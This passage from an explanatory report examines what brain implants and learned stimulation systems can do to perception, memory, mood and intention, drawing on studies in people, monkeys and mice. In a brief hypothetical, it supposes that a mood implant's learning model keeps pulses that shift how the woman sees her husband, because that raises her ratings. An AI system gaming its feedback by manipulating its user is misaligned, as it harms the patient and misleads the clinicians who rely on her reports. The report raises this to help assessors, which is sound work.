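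Suppose scar tissue halves A's response and nobody updates the model. The encoder still selects 8 units and predicts responses of 8 and 4, but the actual responses are 4 and 4. The person might see a dimmer, wider spot, and the encoder could not detect the error unless the device also recorded the responses.

Adding electrodes gives the encoder finer control but makes its predictions harder to check. Even if each of 96 electrodes could only be on or off, there would be far more patterns than anyone could test on a patient, so nearly all of the model's predictions would go untested. The search makes prediction errors worse because it picks the pattern with the best predicted result, and so tends to pick patterns whose results the model overestimates.

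Researchers can't record how a completely blind person's brain responds to images, so many encoders aim for a predicted percept instead of a recorded brain response. *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes how a simulator predicts what the patient would see and training adjusts the encoder until the simulated view resembles the original image. Jacob Granley and colleagues trained an encoder this way for retinal implants, and it did far better than the usual rule of turning brighter pixels into stronger current. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* provides a simulator for the visual cortex. But if a simulator is wrong about a particular patient, the encoder will learn to give her the wrong picture.

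The patient's feedback can correct some of these errors. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (2025), sighted volunteers chose between simulated views, and the encoder adapted to their choices. But people may prefer a clear picture to an accurate one, and an encoder that learns only from their preferences has no separate measure of accuracy.

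Researchers from Zurich, Santa Barbara and Elche have tested a learned encoder in a blind person. According to the eye-care site Eyesmart, they worked in 2024 with a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight through a brain injury and had 96 electrodes in his visual cortex for six months. They trained a neural network on data from the implant, which could both stimulate and record. The team's preprint reports that the network produced the intended neural activity more accurately than conventional methods, and with less current. This study comes closest to level four of all this work on perception, but it was limited to supervised sessions with one man and aimed to control neural activity in a small patch of cortex.

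Confirming that stimulation produces the right neural activity doesn't confirm that it produces the right experience. Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time are implanted* (2025) gives experts' reactions to a study by Fabrizio Grani and colleagues that compared neural activity with what two blind volunteers saw. Neurons near the stimulating electrode were more active when the volunteers saw a phosphene (a spot of light) than when they did not. In one volunteer, stronger activity also went with brighter phosphenes. A device could use such recordings to calibrate thousands of electrodes without asking the patient about each one. But Chris Klink, a neuroscientist who was not involved, pointed out that the calibration would itself make the patient see many phosphenes. The study also dealt only with single spots, so it can't show whether recordings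 could reveal that someone is seeing the wrong face.

A learned encoder may also produce pulses that are unsafe for the tissue. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) uses a method from software testing to search for images that make an encoder produce such pulses. One of the encoders it tested was trained using image quality and user feedback, without any explicit safety limits.

### Why more electrodes may not mean a sharper picture

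Ione Fine and Geoffrey Boynton (2024) built a "virtual patient", a simulation that predicts what someone would see from a series of electrical pulses. Each neuron in the visual cortex responds to a patch of the visual field, and each electrode activates many neurons whose patches overlap, so once the electrodes are close together, adding more does little to sharpen the picture. In one of their simulations, a film of a cat was still blurry with 45,000 electrodes.

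This result is a good reason to doubt Elon Musk's claim that Blindsight, Neuralink's planned visual implant, could eventually surpass natural sight, at least in sharpness. The result comes from a model, though, and the limit might not apply to an encoder that could activate individually chosen neurons. The mouse experiments activated neurons this way, but they required genetic modification and a microscope aimed at the brain.

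Neuralink's published evidence is much more modest than Musk's claim. In June 2025, Bloomberg reported a company engineer's description of tests in a monkey with the implant. At least two-thirds of the time, the monkey moved its eyes towards something the researchers were trying to make it see. It probably saw a spot in roughly the right place. Five years earlier, Xing Chen and colleagues had implanted about 1,000 electrodes in monkeys' visual cortex, and the monkeys could recognise letters.

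Poor resolution limits how much a system can show someone, but it does not rule out small changes to what a sighted person already sees. Restoring a blind patient's view takes thousands of well-placed spots of light, whereas a few electrodes were enough to change a monkey's judgement of motion or make a doctor's face look distorted to a patient.

### Training perception by feedback

A system can also change perception without delivering any current. Kaoru Amano and colleagues did this in 2016 with an MRI scanner that only read brain activity. They used decoded neurofeedback, in which a decoder scores a person's brain activity and the person learns to raise the score.

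Researchers trained a decoder to detect from activity in the early visual areas whether a volunteer was looking at red or green. They then showed the volunteers black-and-white vertical stripes and asked them to make a disc on the screen as large as possible by somehow changing their brain activity. The disc grew when their activity resembled the response to red, and a larger disc earned them more money. The volunteers did not know that the disc had anything to do with colour. After three days of training, they were more likely to see vertical stripes as reddish, and the effect was still present three to five months later.

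Amano's study was small, and so was the change in colour, but the result matters to an assessor because a read-only system produced a lasting change using only a score and a reward. Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021) have since released data from several experiments of this kind in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, so others can examine how the method works. Any brain interface that rewards its user for producing certain activity also trains the user's brain, whether or not its designers intend to change what the user perceives. Nobody has shown that an interface in ordinary use has had this effect on perception.

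Switching a device off is therefore an incomplete test. The doctor's face returned to normal when the current stopped, but the link between vertical stripes and red lasted for months after the training. Stimulation may also have lasting effects. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose natural vision improved after stimulation of the visual cortex, though a single case can't establish that the stimulation was the cause.

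### What researchers have achieved so far

| Change to perception | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|
| Adding or disguising objects, or replacing the whole view, through a headset | People, in several studies of 20 to 27 participants |
| Evoking spots of light, simple shapes and touch with electrodes | People, usually one to three at a time |
| Restoring enough central vision to read, through the retina | People, in a trial of 38 |
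| Distorting a real face with current | One person, only while the current was on |
| Creating a lasting link between orientation and colour by feedback | A small group of people |
| Pushing judgements of motion in a chosen direction with current | Monkeys |
| Triggering a learned visual response by activating chosen neurons | Mice |
| Writing a detailed, lifelike scene into the cortex | Neither people nor animals |
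| Removing one chosen object from sight by stimulating the cortex | Neither people nor animals |
| Learning, over weeks of ordinary use, to alter a person's view of the world without their noticing | Neither people nor animals |

The woman's mood implant is therefore very unlikely to make her hallucinate her husband. A small shift in how she perceives him, such as his neutral expression beginning to look friendly, is harder to rule out. No experiment has shown a mood implant doing this, but her model could learn to keep any pulses that did, because seeing him as friendlier would probably raise her ratings.

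## Checking what the system can do to memory

If a system slowly made her husband's face look friendlier, the woman with the mood implant might still notice by remembering how he used to look to her. That check fails if the system can change her memory too. It could do so in four ways, some much harder than others:

- Strengthening a memory as it forms. She remembers Tuesday's walk with her husband better than she otherwise would.
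- Favouring one memory at recall. When someone asks about last spring, she thinks of the walk and not of the quarrel that followed.
- Attaching a false association. She remembers the quarrel correctly, but with a warm feeling that came from the implant.
- Creating a memory of something that never happened. She remembers making up with him, and they never did.

### How the brain stores and recalls a memory

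An experience activates a scattered group of neurons, and lasting changes in those neurons and their connections preserve a trace of it, called an engram. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe two experiments in mice that linked engrams to particular cells. In one, researchers disrupted a fearful memory by killing the few neurons that held it in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. In the other, researchers reactivated cells in the hippocampus that had been active during a frightening experience, and the mice recalled it without any reminder.

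The hippocampus forms new memories quickly. Repeated reactivation gradually turns them into long-term memories through exchanges between the hippocampus and the cortex, according to the review *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026). Recall begins when a cue, such as a smell or a question, reactivates a stored memory trace, according to Frankland, Josselyn and Köhler's *The neurobiological foundation of memory retrieval* (2019). Recalling a memory also makes it temporarily unstable. The brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation, and the new version may differ from the old one.

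### Strengthening a memory as it forms

*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. The patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did some arithmetic and then recalled as many nouns as they could. In the first sessions, the researchers recorded brain activity without stimulation and used the recordings to train a decoder for each patient. The decoder used brain activity to estimate the probability that the patient would later recall the word on the screen. In later sessions, the system delivered half a second of current whenever the estimate fell below 50%.

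The decoders were only slightly better than guessing. Given one word that a patient later recalled and one that the patient forgot, they ranked the recalled word higher about 61% of the time. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the chance of recalling a word by 15% in relative terms (an odds ratio of 1.18). That would take these patients from their normal recall of about 26% of the words to about 30%. The result only just reached statistical significance. At other sites, recall fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

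Later studies support the effect but show how much it depends on where and when the brain is stimulated. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects* reports that, in 47 patients, stimulation improved memory when the electrode was near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (2026) again reports better recall when a decoder timed the pulses, and notes that earlier gains depended on this timing.

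*Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* reports that stimulation pulses improved recall when the decoder indicated that the brain was storing words poorly, and reduced it when the brain was storing them well. The same hardware could therefore weaken memories if its software sent pulses when the brain was storing words well. An assessor needs to see the rule that triggers the pulses as well as the position of the electrodes.

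In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tried to supply the signal that the hippocampus would normally produce. During memory formation, one part of the hippocampus, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1. For each patient, the researchers built a model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's, and they delivered the predicted pattern to CA1 as pulses while the patient studied a picture. The model used no information about what was in the picture. The researchers had developed the method in rodents and other primates, according to *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*. The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) reports that the model's patterns worked significantly better than random pulses of the same strength and frequency.

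Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to target memories of particular content. They showed 14 epilepsy patients pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles and recorded from the hippocampus. For each patient and category they calculated a firing pattern, removing whatever the categories had in common. They then delivered these fixed patterns while the patients studied new pictures, and later tested which ones the patients recognised.

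Recognition changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, improving in roughly 15% and worsening in roughly 7%. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, it changed in 37.9% of combinations, with more than four gains for every loss. Nearly all the gains came from this group, so people with normal memory have little reason to expect a benefit. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns represented the categories with low accuracy.

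A selective boost could still bias what someone remembers. Suppose the woman's implant improved memory by 15%, as in the word-list experiment, but only when it estimated that she was in a good mood. If she normally remembered 26 of every 100 moments, she would now remember about 30 of every 100 pleasant moments and still 26 of every 100 unpleasant ones. Pleasant moments would make up 54% of what she remembered instead of 50%. She would have no obvious way to detect this small bias.

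### Favouring one memory at recall

Researchers can reduce or restore recall in mice. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) describes experiments in which mice showed less fear after light silenced the cells of a fearful memory. In another experiment, light reactivated memories from infancy that adult mice had apparently forgotten.

Ezzyat and colleagues note that doctors have sometimes evoked experiences resembling memories by stimulating people's lateral temporal cortex. This falls far short of choosing which memory comes to mind. A phone can do that more easily, by showing its owner a photograph of a walk and none from the week of a quarrel.

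### Attaching a false association

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. The experiment took four steps:

1. The researchers modified neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, so that active cells would produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food blocked this labelling until the researchers wanted it.
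2. They stopped the drug and let the mice explore box A, which labelled the cells that were active there. Then they restarted the drug so that no more cells would be labelled.
3. The next day, they put the mice in box B and gave them electric shocks to the feet while shining light on the labelled cells from box A.
4. They later returned the mice to box A without the light. The mice froze, as frightened mice do, although they had never received a shock there.

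The mice did not freeze in an unfamiliar box C, so they had not become afraid of all boxes. Mice without the light-sensitive protein did not develop the fear, and neither did mice that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. The first test used only 8 treated mice and 6 controls, but the researchers repeated the result with more mice. In a further experiment, mice with the false memory avoided a chamber they associated with the shock.

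These mice had explored box A and had received a shock, so only the link between the two was false. Creating that link also weakened a true memory. The treated mice showed less fear of box B, where the shock had occurred, than mice that received no light.

The same procedure failed in CA1. Exploring two different boxes activated groups of cells that overlapped by about 30% there, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may represent places more through the timing of activity than through which cells are active. *A cortical cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex* (2022) reported a similar false association in mice after researchers stimulated labelled cells in the cortex, so this kind of manipulation can also work outside the hippocampus.

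### Creating a memory without the experience

In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained mice to avoid an odour by stimulating their brains with light, without using the odour or a shock. Normally, a mouse that smells the chemical acetophenone just before a shock learns to avoid it. Acetophenone activates a particular cluster of nerve endings in the mouse's smell system, so the researchers stimulated that cluster in place of the odour, and a pathway that signals something unpleasant in place of the shock. When the mice could then choose between real acetophenone and another odour, they avoided acetophenone, although they had never smelled it. When the researchers stimulated a reward pathway instead, the mice preferred acetophenone.

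Mice learned the link only when the two kinds of stimulation occurred together. Twelve mice received the odour signal paired with the unpleasant one, while eight received the same signals separately and did not learn the link. The reward version used ten mice in each group. Like a natural memory, the artificial one depended on the amygdala.

Vetere and colleagues also compared activity across 18 brain regions during recall of real and artificial memories and found a strong correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. But the correlation was 0.80 between mice given only the odour and mice given only its artificial substitute, with neither paired with anything else. Most of the similarity may therefore come from how the brain processes the odour. The mice's behaviour and the role of the amygdala are better evidence that the memories were alike.

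Young zebra finches normally memorise their father's song and then practise until they can reproduce it. *How Does Memory Guide Learning?* (Zhao and Roberts, 2020) describes an experiment, first published in 2019, that replaced part of the father's lesson. The researchers used light to activate a pathway from the birds' hearing system to the system that controls song. Birds that received long pulses grew up to sing abnormally long syllables, and birds that received short pulses sang abnormally short ones. When the researchers destroyed the pathway in birds that had already formed the memory, the birds could still learn and produce their song, so the memory was stored elsewhere.

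Both experiments created a memory without the usual experience, but neither created an episode. The mice acquired an attitude to an odour, and the birds acquired a target length for a syllable. Nobody knows whether the mice had any sense of a past event.

### False memories through the senses

Psychologists have created false memories in people without any access to the brain. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, 25% of participants came to remember being lost in a shopping mall as children, though it had not happened. In a larger replication, 35% did. In another experiment, researchers showed people a fake photograph of an event from their childhood and guided them to imagine the event over three interviews. Half of them developed a complete or partial false memory of it.

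These methods required a researcher to prepare the material and win the participant's trust. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI-edited pictures could distort memory without an interviewer. Two hundred American adults, in four groups of 50, viewed 24 photographs in two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then viewed a second set. For two groups, AI had altered 12 of the pictures in the second set, for example by changing a bride's expression or adding a military vehicle. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs, and the researchers counted each wrong answer about those 12 as a false memory.

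| Second set | False memories | Confidence in them, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 4.54 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 4.38 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 5.03 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 5.41 |

Videos of edited photographs roughly doubled the number of false memories, from 2.3 to 4.6 out of 12, and made people more confident in those memories. Being sceptical of the media or familiar with AI filters did not clearly protect people. The second set of images carried an "AI-enhanced image" label in every group, so the label did not prevent the effect. Because there was no unlabelled group, the study can't show whether the label reduced the effect.

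The experiment tested memory of photographs that had no personal meaning, and did so within minutes. Some participants may have confused the two sets of pictures without losing their memory of the first. Someone who lived through a wedding has many other memories of it, which could make one edited photograph less convincing. But people look at their own photographs repeatedly, often years later when those other memories have faded, which could have the opposite effect. The study did not test either possibility.

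### From word lists to whole episodes

Improving someone's memory for a word does not require identifying the word. Ezzyat's system made only a yes-or-no decision about each one. Creating a false association requires knowing which cells represent an existing memory. Ramirez's team found them by genetically labelling cells while the mouse was in the box, a method that nobody can use in the human brain today. An implanted episode would also need people, places and events in a plausible order, and it would have to fit into the rest of the person's life.

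Vetere's team could write both halves of an association because the odour and the two feelings each had a known location in the mouse brain. A memory of reconciling with one's husband has no known location. Roeder's team had trouble producing accurate patterns even for broad categories such as animals and tools. More electrodes may help, but researchers would still have to find out what each pattern means to a particular person.

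Memory implants are also far from routine treatment. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) compares six medical uses of closed-loop stimulation by clinical maturity. It rates epilepsy and chronic pain as established, and memory loss is not among the six.

An implant can slightly improve or impair a patient's memory for words or pictures in supervised sessions. Nobody has used one to plant a chosen false association or a false episode in a person, though pictures and conversation can already plant both in some people. If the woman's implant came with an app that showed her AI-enhanced photographs of her "progress", an assessor should worry more about the photographs than the electrodes.

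### Losing the comparison

The woman judges her treatment partly by comparing the present with what she remembers:

perceived improvement = current mood − remembered earlier mood

Suppose her mood was 4 out of 10 in the months before surgery and is still 4. If she now remembers it as 2, she will honestly report an improvement of 2 points. Her current rating is correct, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. A memory error can also hide a real benefit. If her mood has risen from 4 to 7 but she remembers it as 7 before surgery, she may decide that the implant has done nothing and ask for its removal.

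Her certainty would be poor evidence that she remembers correctly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the case of Steve Titus, whom a crime victim hesitantly picked out from photographs in 1980. By the trial, the victim was much more confident, partly because of suggestive police procedures, and the court convicted Titus, who was innocent.

Even a clinic's follow-up questions might change the memory they are meant to test. Each time the woman recalls the months before surgery, that memory becomes unstable again, and the implant may be raising her mood at the same time. Ramirez and colleagues speculate that some human false memories form similarly, when a person recalls something during an unrelated but emotionally powerful event. No one has tested whether mood stimulation can have this effect.

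Switching the implant off might not restore the patient's earlier memories, just as it might not reverse trained changes to perception. Ramirez's mice still feared box A when the light was off, and Zhao's birds kept their song after losing the pathway used to teach it to them. To compare the patient's current memories with her earlier ones, the clinic would need a record that she made before surgery and that the system could not alter.

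## Checking what the system can do to mood, desire and the will to act

A record from before surgery could show the woman's clinic that her mood and plans have changed, but not why. Electrical stimulation can make people want something without enjoying it, and it can produce an intention that feels like their own. So if she asks to keep the implant or have it turned up, that doesn't necessarily mean it makes her feel better.

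### Wanting without liking

While testing a rat with an electrode in its brain, James Olds noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had last received a pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work to stimulate themselves. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats leap over hurdles or endure electric shocks to their feet to reach the lever that delivers the stimulation, and that some press it for 24 hours or more until they drop from exhaustion.

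Lever pressing shows only that a rat wants the stimulation, although Olds called such sites "pleasure centers". To measure pleasure separately, researchers watch the rat's face. Rats lick rhythmically when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human infants react similarly. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats, which then ate at least four times as much as usual. The rats' faces showed no extra enjoyment of sugar, and some gaped as if it were bitter. Berridge calls the drive to get something "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking".

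Researchers can increase liking too, but at far fewer sites. In the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, opioid drugs double a rat's signs of enjoyment only within about one cubic millimetre. Raising dopamine at the same spot increases wanting and leaves liking unchanged. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports another small area where liking can be increased. An electrode affects all the neurons around it, so it may increase wanting more easily than liking. But most of this evidence is about how much rats enjoy sweet tastes, which is very different from a person's contentment with her life.

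Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, let patients control their own electrodes. He reported that his best-known subject, a 24-year-old man called patient B-19, pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a session and protested whenever someone took it away. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath as writing that the man reported pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal, but Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt good. Heath's own *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) had already described two patients who frequently stimulated themselves for reasons other than pleasure. One of them felt that he was about to remember something and kept pressing to bring the memory into focus.

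Heath's work was unethical as well as unreliable. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so he was hardly free to refuse. Heath was trying to make him heterosexual, and paid a prostitute to have sex with him while the researchers stimulated his brain. Many of the other patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) notes that for almost 20 years, nearly all professional and popular accounts praised the programme.

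*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose thalamic electrode gave her erotic sensations. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. According to the part of the case report reprinted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She sometimes begged someone to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

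This woman felt pleasure, so her case isn't purely one of wanting without liking. But she kept wanting the stimulation even though it came with anxiety attacks and almost complete inactivity, and at times she wanted help to stop. Portenoy and colleagues conclude that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One case is enough to show that this is possible, but not to estimate how often it happens.

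A patient's demand for more stimulation is poor evidence that the stimulation is helping her. Clinicians should ask separately how much she wants it, how it feels, and whether she still does the other things she cares about.

### Intentions produced by current

Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven people who were awake during surgery for brain tumours. A weak current to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made the patients want to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk. A stronger current made them believe they had done so, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made the patients move, but they firmly denied having moved.

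They also described the desires as their own. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) reports that all of them used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting. One man said, "I felt a desire to lick my lips". By contrast, when Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area in 1991, people felt an irrepressible urge that seemed to go beyond their own will.

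Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, tested people who were already moving deliberately. During brain surgery, patients turned a handle and said "OK" while the hand worked normally or "stop" if it did not. Stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand, but in eight of nine trials the patient kept saying "OK". In four more trials, the researchers asked just after the stimulation, and each time the patient claimed to have kept moving. Stimulating an area that handles touch also stopped the hand, but the patients always noticed.

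| Site of stimulation | What the body did | What the patient reported |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex, weaker current | Stayed still | A desire to move |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current | Stayed still | Having moved |
| Premotor cortex, at rest | Moved | Not having moved |
| Premotor cortex, during a deliberate movement | Stopped | Still moving |
| Supplementary motor area, weaker current | Stayed still | An urge that felt imposed |

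These studies are small, and their subjects had brain tumours or other conditions that required surgery. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* found that magnetic pulses over the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement, though the pulses were shorter than Desmurget's and mostly reached a different spot. *Free will debates* raises the more basic problem that Desmurget's team did not test whether patients could tell a stimulated intention from one of their own. If patients could, they might learn to recognise the device's influence.

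A desire to lick one's lips is also much simpler than a decision to give up teaching, and no one has used an electrode to produce a decision of that kind. But the experiments do show that feeling that an intention is one's own, or being sure of having acted on it, doesn't establish where it came from.

### Wishes that depend on the settings

Doctors have seen more complicated wishes appear during deep brain stimulation. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on stimulating the nucleus accumbens in people with severe depression. One man noticed no change when the current came on, but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral. He went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed 12 years earlier, before her depression. The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on.

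Both wishes were sensible, and treatment for depression is meant to restore an interest in life. Other wishes are harder to explain as recovery. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who became a devoted fan of Johnny Cash after doctors stimulated the same region to treat his obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before. In a case from 2003, a woman with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating Parkinson's disease, acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and went on shopping binges. She later came to believe that her sons were conspiring to take her money.

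A wish that comes and goes with the current is better evidence of the device's influence than one that simply appears after surgery. But doctors tend to publish striking cases, so these reports are little help in estimating how many patients have such changes.

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. When his doctor tested different voltages, the higher ones made him so happy that he found it overwhelming, so they settled on a moderate setting. The next day he asked for a slightly higher one because he wanted to feel somewhat happier over the coming weeks, but the doctor declined.

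He made that request at the moderate setting, so the higher voltage did not directly produce it. His memory of feeling so happy may have influenced him, but people often ask for more of something they have enjoyed, and that does not make the request irrational. The doctor had to decide whether to make him happier than treating his disorder required. That decision is harder for someone with depression, since low mood is part of the illness.

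### Which state's judgement should count

If a patient gives different answers at different stimulation settings, doctors have to decide which to follow. Albert Leentjens and colleagues described such a case in 2004. Stimulation let a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease move reasonably well, but it also made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. With the stimulation off, he thought clearly but could not get out of bed. Drugs and changes to the settings did not solve the problem. His doctors judged him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

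The argument for following what a patient says when the stimulation is off is that the current is not shaping the answer at that moment. This was a good reason in the Dutch man's case, because mania had impaired his judgement. It is a weaker reason in depression, because switching off the treatment can bring back the hopelessness that makes every treatment seem pointless. Some effects could also remain after the current stops, as they did with trained perception.

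A patient receiving brain stimulation knows what life with the treatment is like, and she may be free of an illness that distorted her earlier wishes. But the stimulation may also be why she approves of the treatment.

A statement made before surgery avoids that problem, but no one can fully anticipate how recovery will feel. A woman who has been depressed since her teens might set modest goals and reasonably revise them once she is well. If a clinic held her to the old goals, it would be holding her to choices shaped by her illness.

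Testing whether the woman with the implant is competent to decide may not help either, because she could understand her options perfectly at every setting and still prefer quiet days with the current on and teaching with it off. Her clinic should ask her what she wants at more than one setting, wherever that is safe, and tell her if her answers differ. If she has to choose, the aims she set before surgery are the best starting point, but she should be able to revise them after learning how the settings affect what she wants.

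### Closed loops for depression and Parkinson's disease

Constant stimulation has a mixed record in treating depression. In a trial that Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published in 2017, doctors implanted electrodes in 90 people but left the current off for a third of them. Six months later, 20% of those with the current on and 17% of those with it off had improved enough to count as responders. Patients can therefore improve after surgery without stimulation, perhaps because of hope, extra care or the natural course of the illness.

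Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) tried to deliver current only when it was needed, in a 36-year-old woman whose depression had resisted other treatments. They first placed temporary electrodes in several brain regions for ten days to find a signal that tracked her symptoms and a site where stimulation relieved them. They then gave her a permanent implant. When fast electrical activity in her amygdala crossed a threshold, the device sent six seconds of current to the ventral capsule and ventral striatum. It could do this up to 300 times a day, or 30 minutes in total. Her score on a 60-point depression scale soon fell from the mid-thirties to 14, and within months it was below 10, which counts as remission.

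This is an impressive result for one person, but it can't show how many others would benefit. The researchers had also found the signal by comparing her brain activity with her own reports of her symptoms. If the stimulation later changed how she judged her mood, the signal and her reports could stop matching, and neither alone would show which was wrong. Unlike the example implant, her device followed a rule the researchers had set, so it belongs at level three.

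Lu and Miao write in their abstract that closed-loop systems have proved more effective than conventional stimulation, but they are more cautious in their table of clinical evidence. They list depression as "exploratory", based on this one patient. For Parkinson's disease, they list two studies. In one, of five people, adaptive stimulation improved movement 35% more than constant stimulation. The other, of 62 people, found that adaptive stimulation gave similar control of movement with fewer side effects.

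Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease usually follows beta activity, a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger when movement is stiff and slow. In a common design, the device increases the current when beta activity rises above an upper threshold, reduces it when beta activity falls below a lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025. But the subthalamic nucleus affects mood as well as movement, as the case of the woman with the shopping binges shows. A device that follows only beta activity could control a patient's stiffness well but fail to detect that she was becoming manic.

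Systems that learn their own rules are further from routine use. *From trade-offs to translation* (Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive devices for the nervous system as still at an early stage. The devices closest to wide use mainly aim to match existing treatment with fewer side effects or battery replacements. Controllers that predict the effects of stimulation or learn by trial and error are still rarely used in people, partly because they need too much computing power.

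### Does stimulation change who people are?

Some patients say they no longer feel like themselves. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after surgery, and 19 of them said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. The philosopher Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 people with the disease for *I Miss Being Me*. Some felt distressingly estranged from themselves, while others felt they had regained abilities and parts of themselves that the disease had taken.

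Gilbert also co-wrote the best-known reply to the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality. He, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists were writing more and more about such changes, but that very few first-hand studies supported the claim. The problem persists in *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* (2026), where Chandra, Ramaprasad and Rangaswamy write that these devices "are known to alter mood, identity" but do not say how often. Their recommendation that doctors revisit consent regularly is sensible even if the changes are rare.

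Gilbert's two positions are compatible. Interviews can establish that some patients feel estranged, but they can't measure how common this is or show that the current caused it. Parkinson's disease can itself change personality, and some drugs for it can cause compulsive gambling or shopping. Doctors often reduce those drugs after surgery, which may leave a patient apathetic. Someone who can suddenly move again may also want a different marriage or job, even if the current hasn't directly changed her character.

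In psychiatry, a change in personality may even be what the patient hoped for. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some said they had become more themselves because the illness no longer took up their lives. A questionnaire might show the same increase in confidence for a patient who felt restored and for one who felt like a stranger to herself.

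Relatives may notice changes that patients miss. When Catharina Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers about personality changes after surgery, a larger share of caregivers than patients reported them. Some caregivers may have been wrong. A husband used to making the decisions, for example, might see his wife's recovery as a change for the worse. Caregivers' reports are most useful when they describe something specific, such as a patient who has stopped phoning her friends.

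### Explaining a choice one did not make

If the clinic asks the woman why she gave up teaching, she may say that she has learned to enjoy a quiet life. She could be sincere and still be wrong about the cause. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 how easily this can happen. They gave 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

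Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had not made without hesitation, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

Choosing between strangers' faces matters far less than giving up a career, and a person has many more reminders of why she wanted to teach. The researchers also changed the photograph, not anyone's brain activity, so the study doesn't show that people explain stimulated desires in the same way. But it does show that a fluent, sincere explanation can come after the fact. The woman's explanation may be a good guide to what she values now but weak evidence that those values led to her decision.

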